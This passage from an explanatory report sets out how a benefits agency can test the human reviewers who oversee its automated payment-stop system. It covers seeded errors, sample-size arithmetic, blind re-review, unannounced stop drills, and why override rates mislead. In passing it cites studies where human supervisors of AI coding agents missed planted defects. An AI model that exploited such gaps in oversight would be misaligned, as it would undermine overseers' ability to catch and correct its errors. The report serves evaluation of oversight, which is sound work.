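The difference in healthy cases could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers is too large for that. In the later session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed at work. The first readings took place in a clinic and the later ones in a laboratory, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap. The researchers point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the gap.

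People who rarely find anything become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that they also look at fewer of the objects in each image. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, people watching several video feeds also missed more threats when threats were rare, about 45% when only two appeared in two hours compared with 25% when they were more frequent. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

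All of this research concerns visual search, so the size of the effect among people who read benefit files is unknown. Even so, a test in which half the files are wrong may well overstate the share of errors reviewers will catch at work. Improving the system may also lower that share, because reviewers will have fewer errors to find.

The agency should therefore plant its errors slowly, in the normal queue. It can take past cases in which the system wrongly proposed a stop, change the names and dates, and add five a day to the 235 reviewers already see. This would raise the share of wrong proposals only from about 16% to 17%. The planted cases should contain the system's real kinds of mistake, in roughly the proportions the auditor finds, and the software must prevent any decision on them from affecting a real person's payment. The set will not include mistakes that nobody has noticed, so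 the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors may be too high.

### How many seeded errors are enough

To estimate a catch rate *h* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the agency needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*) / *d*²

seeded errors. If the catch rate is around 40%, as under the agency's original review, a margin of ten percentage points requires 93. At five a day, this takes 19 working days and about 19 hours of reviewers' time, which costs roughly €750. A margin of five points requires 369. If the rate is around 80%, 62 are enough for a ten-point margin.

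A different calculation applies when reviewers catch every error. If they miss a share *m* of errors on average, the probability that they miss none in *n* tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a miss, the true miss rate is probably below 3/*n*. Thirty tests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, and the agency would need about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

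Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the agency makes ten versions of the same wage error, a reviewer who understands one will probably catch the others. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 93 seeded errors provide about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 14. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, originally treated 24 planted defects as independent. Its result on planted defects no longer held after it corrected for clustering.

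### Re-reviewing cases to find false overrides

Seeded errors measure what reviewers miss. To find the justified stops that reviewers refuse, a second person has to judge a random sample of the cases they decided, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The second person should see any new information the first reviewer obtained, such as a note of a phone call, but not the first reviewer's conclusion.

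A random sample would contain few refusals, so sampling refusals and approvals separately is more efficient. Suppose reviewers refuse 330 proposed stops and approve 2,020 over ten days. The second person checks 100 of the refusals and finds that 12 of those stops were justified, which implies about 40 among all 330. A check of 200 approvals finds seven wrongful stops, which implies about 71 among all 2,020. Subtracting those 71 from the approvals and adding the 40 justified stops that were refused gives about 1,989 justified stops. Reviewers refused 40 of these, a false override rate of 2%.

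The same sample gives a catch rate for real errors. Reviewers caught 290 and missed about 71, a rate of 80%. But that estimate depends on seven cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 67% to 91% by chance alone. Checking the sample takes 60 hours, three times as long as checking the 93 planted errors. The agency needs both methods, because planted errors give a more precise estimate for less work, while the sample can show whether they resemble real errors. If reviewers catch 85% of planted errors and the range for real errors is 40% to 65%, the planted errors are too easy to catch.

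### Timing a full stop

A drill measures how long staff take to stop the system. On an ordinary day, the director could have a technician add 200 fictitious people to the system's batch, all entitled to their money, and have the system propose stopping every payment. Timing starts when the batch is ready and ends when none of the proposed stops can take effect, including in the overnight payment run. An observer separately records how long staff take to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act.

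This drill should trigger the automatic freeze on large batches, so it mainly tests whether the duty manager investigates or just releases the batch. A second drill with 50 fictitious people would usually stay below the freeze limit, so it would test whether anyone notices the fictitious files. If no reviewer sees those files, the auditor's daily sample of 35 would contain about two of them.

Staff should not know the date of a drill in advance. An announced drill, which a Council of the EU text on aviation security calls an "overt test", shows whether people can operate the stop control, but not whether they would notice the fault. Knight Capital's staff might well have passed an announced drill, but an unannounced one could have revealed that nobody read the warning emails.

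The director should compare the time taken in the slowest drill with the time available, and hold some drills when the usual manager is away. Few organisations can run enough drills to be certain, because even ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. If stopping the real machine is dangerous, as with a car or an aircraft, the director should hold the drill in a simulator.

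### Tracking results by hour, workload and reviewer

An average can hide the times when supervision fails. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers caught fewer of them as the session went on. The agency should record the hour, the queue length and the reviewer for each seeded error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends tracking the median review time against the time allowed, and periodically testing how many seeded errors reviewers catch without the machine's help. A fall in that unaided catch rate could be an early sign that reviewers are losing skill.

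Individual reviewers' scores can mislead because each is based on few errors. If the agency divides 91 seeded errors among seven reviewers, each gets 13. Even if every reviewer catches 80% in the long run, there is about an even chance that at least one will catch eight or fewer of the 13. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer every month would often be punishing someone who was only unlucky.

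The agency should repeat the tests after any substantial change to the system or the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that judged the display only by whether its staff liked it would have adopted it as an improvement.

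*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates three things that organisations often confuse: how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they dealt with a planted defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because the generic checks they ran could not have exposed them.

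A new version of the machine can also need more or less supervision, even if its accuracy hardly changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At the benefits agency, a difference that large would mean reviewing 96 more files a day, or 19 hours of work.

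### Why the override rate proves nothing alone

Suppose that two offices each handle 1,000 cases, and the reviewers in both refuse 30.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the machine gets wrong | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 28 | 5 |
| Right proposals refused | 2 | 25 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 93% | 3% |
| Errors after review | 4 | 170 |

Office A has a good machine and attentive reviewers, who remove most of its few errors. Office B has a poor machine, and its reviewers refuse right and wrong proposals at the same rate, which adds 20 errors. A regulator who knew only that both offices refuse 3% of proposals could not tell them apart. A target of 5% would not help, because Office B could meet it by refusing more proposals at random.

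The override rate becomes useful once someone has measured the machine's error rate separately. Reviewers must override the machine to catch an error, so the share of errors they catch can be no higher than the override rate divided by the machine's error rate. In Office B, that limit is 3% divided by 15%, or 20%, so an audit of the machine alone would be enough to show that the office has a problem. In Office A, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out, so the office needs seeded errors or a second review to find out how good its reviewers are.

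### Objections to seeded errors

Supervisors may be able to tell planted errors from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 projected images, and the officers judged 34% of them unrealistic. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would put them. Officers might learn to look for these flaws instead of the weapon, so their hit rate on projected images probably overstates how many real threats they would find.

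Undercover tests in the United States also give reason not to treat 88% as the chance of finding a real bomb. Testers got 95% of dangerous items past airport security in 2015, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. Two years later, undercover officers still got mock weapons through more than 70% of the time, IFSEC Global reports. These tests covered whole checkpoints in another country, so their results can't be compared directly with the 88% figure.

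Planting cases more carefully answers much of this objection. None of the radiologists in the hospital study reported recognising a planted case. Officers who do well on projected images also do better on a separate certification test, so the scores are still useful for comparing people. The agency can check its own planted files by mixing some with real ones and asking a few reviewers to pick out the planted ones.

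People who expect planted errors may also look harder. If the agency plants errors permanently, any extra care becomes part of the arrangement, and the measured rate still applies. If the agency tests for a month and then stops, continuing to quote that rate would be misleading. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can itself help people catch them. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport officers found more weapons during a run of frequent threats and stayed more alert when threats became rare again.

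However, the agency should not count on planted errors to stop reviewers from missing real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people read each image. If the agency plants errors, it should check whether reviewers refuse justified stops more often.

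The objection about trust is harder to answer with data. Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, and they will spend an hour a day on fictitious cases. The test requires the agency to hide which cases are planted, but it can tell reviewers beforehand that it plants errors, reveal each one after the decision, and use the results first to correct workloads and screens. The hospital's radiologists had all agreed in writing to take part.

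### Evidence from live use

Few published evaluations measure supervision in live use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

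The best recent exceptions are the Dane County study and Sweden's mammography trial, which both randomised real cases. They measured how well the whole arrangement worked, which matters most to patients and defendants, but did not plant errors to see how many the judge or the radiologists would catch. Anthropic compared real sessions with and without manual approval, but did not assign them at random. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, examined which outputs a system would pass to reviewers but did not test the reviewers. The hospital study, now more than a decade old, remains one of the clearest examples of planting errors in live work.

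### Deciding what each result should lead to

*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The agency should decide what triggers action before it sees any results, because a director who has already paid for a system will be tempted to accept a poor score.

| Result | What should follow |
|---|---|
| People and system together do better than either alone, and drills stop the system in time | Keep the arrangement and repeat the tests |
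| Reviewers catch errors in an unhurried test but miss them at work | Redesign the caseload, the screen or the referral rule |
| The arrangement works for some kinds of case but not others | Narrow the system to the cases where it works |
| The system does better without reviewers, and its remaining errors are tolerable | Replace the human check with automatic limits, audits and appeals, if the law allows |
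| People do better alone, or no version keeps the harm within the limit | Withdraw the system |

The agency can calculate which test result should trigger a redesign. Under the new design, about 37 wrong stops a day reach the reviewers, and another 13 take effect without anyone reading the file. If reviewers catch only half of those they see, about 32 wrongful stops remain each day, more than the 30 under the original review. The two designs break even at a catch rate of about 55%. Because the test has a ten-point margin, the director should look for a measured rate of at least 65% before concluding that the new design prevents more wrongful stops.

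A score below that would not by itself be a reason to abandon the system. If the same reviewers caught 80% in an unhurried test, the likely cause is their workload or the rarity of errors, and the agency can shorten the queue and test again. If they caught only half in the unhurried test, more time will not help. They may need evidence that is not in the file. Until the agency can supply it, the system should not propose stops in those cases.
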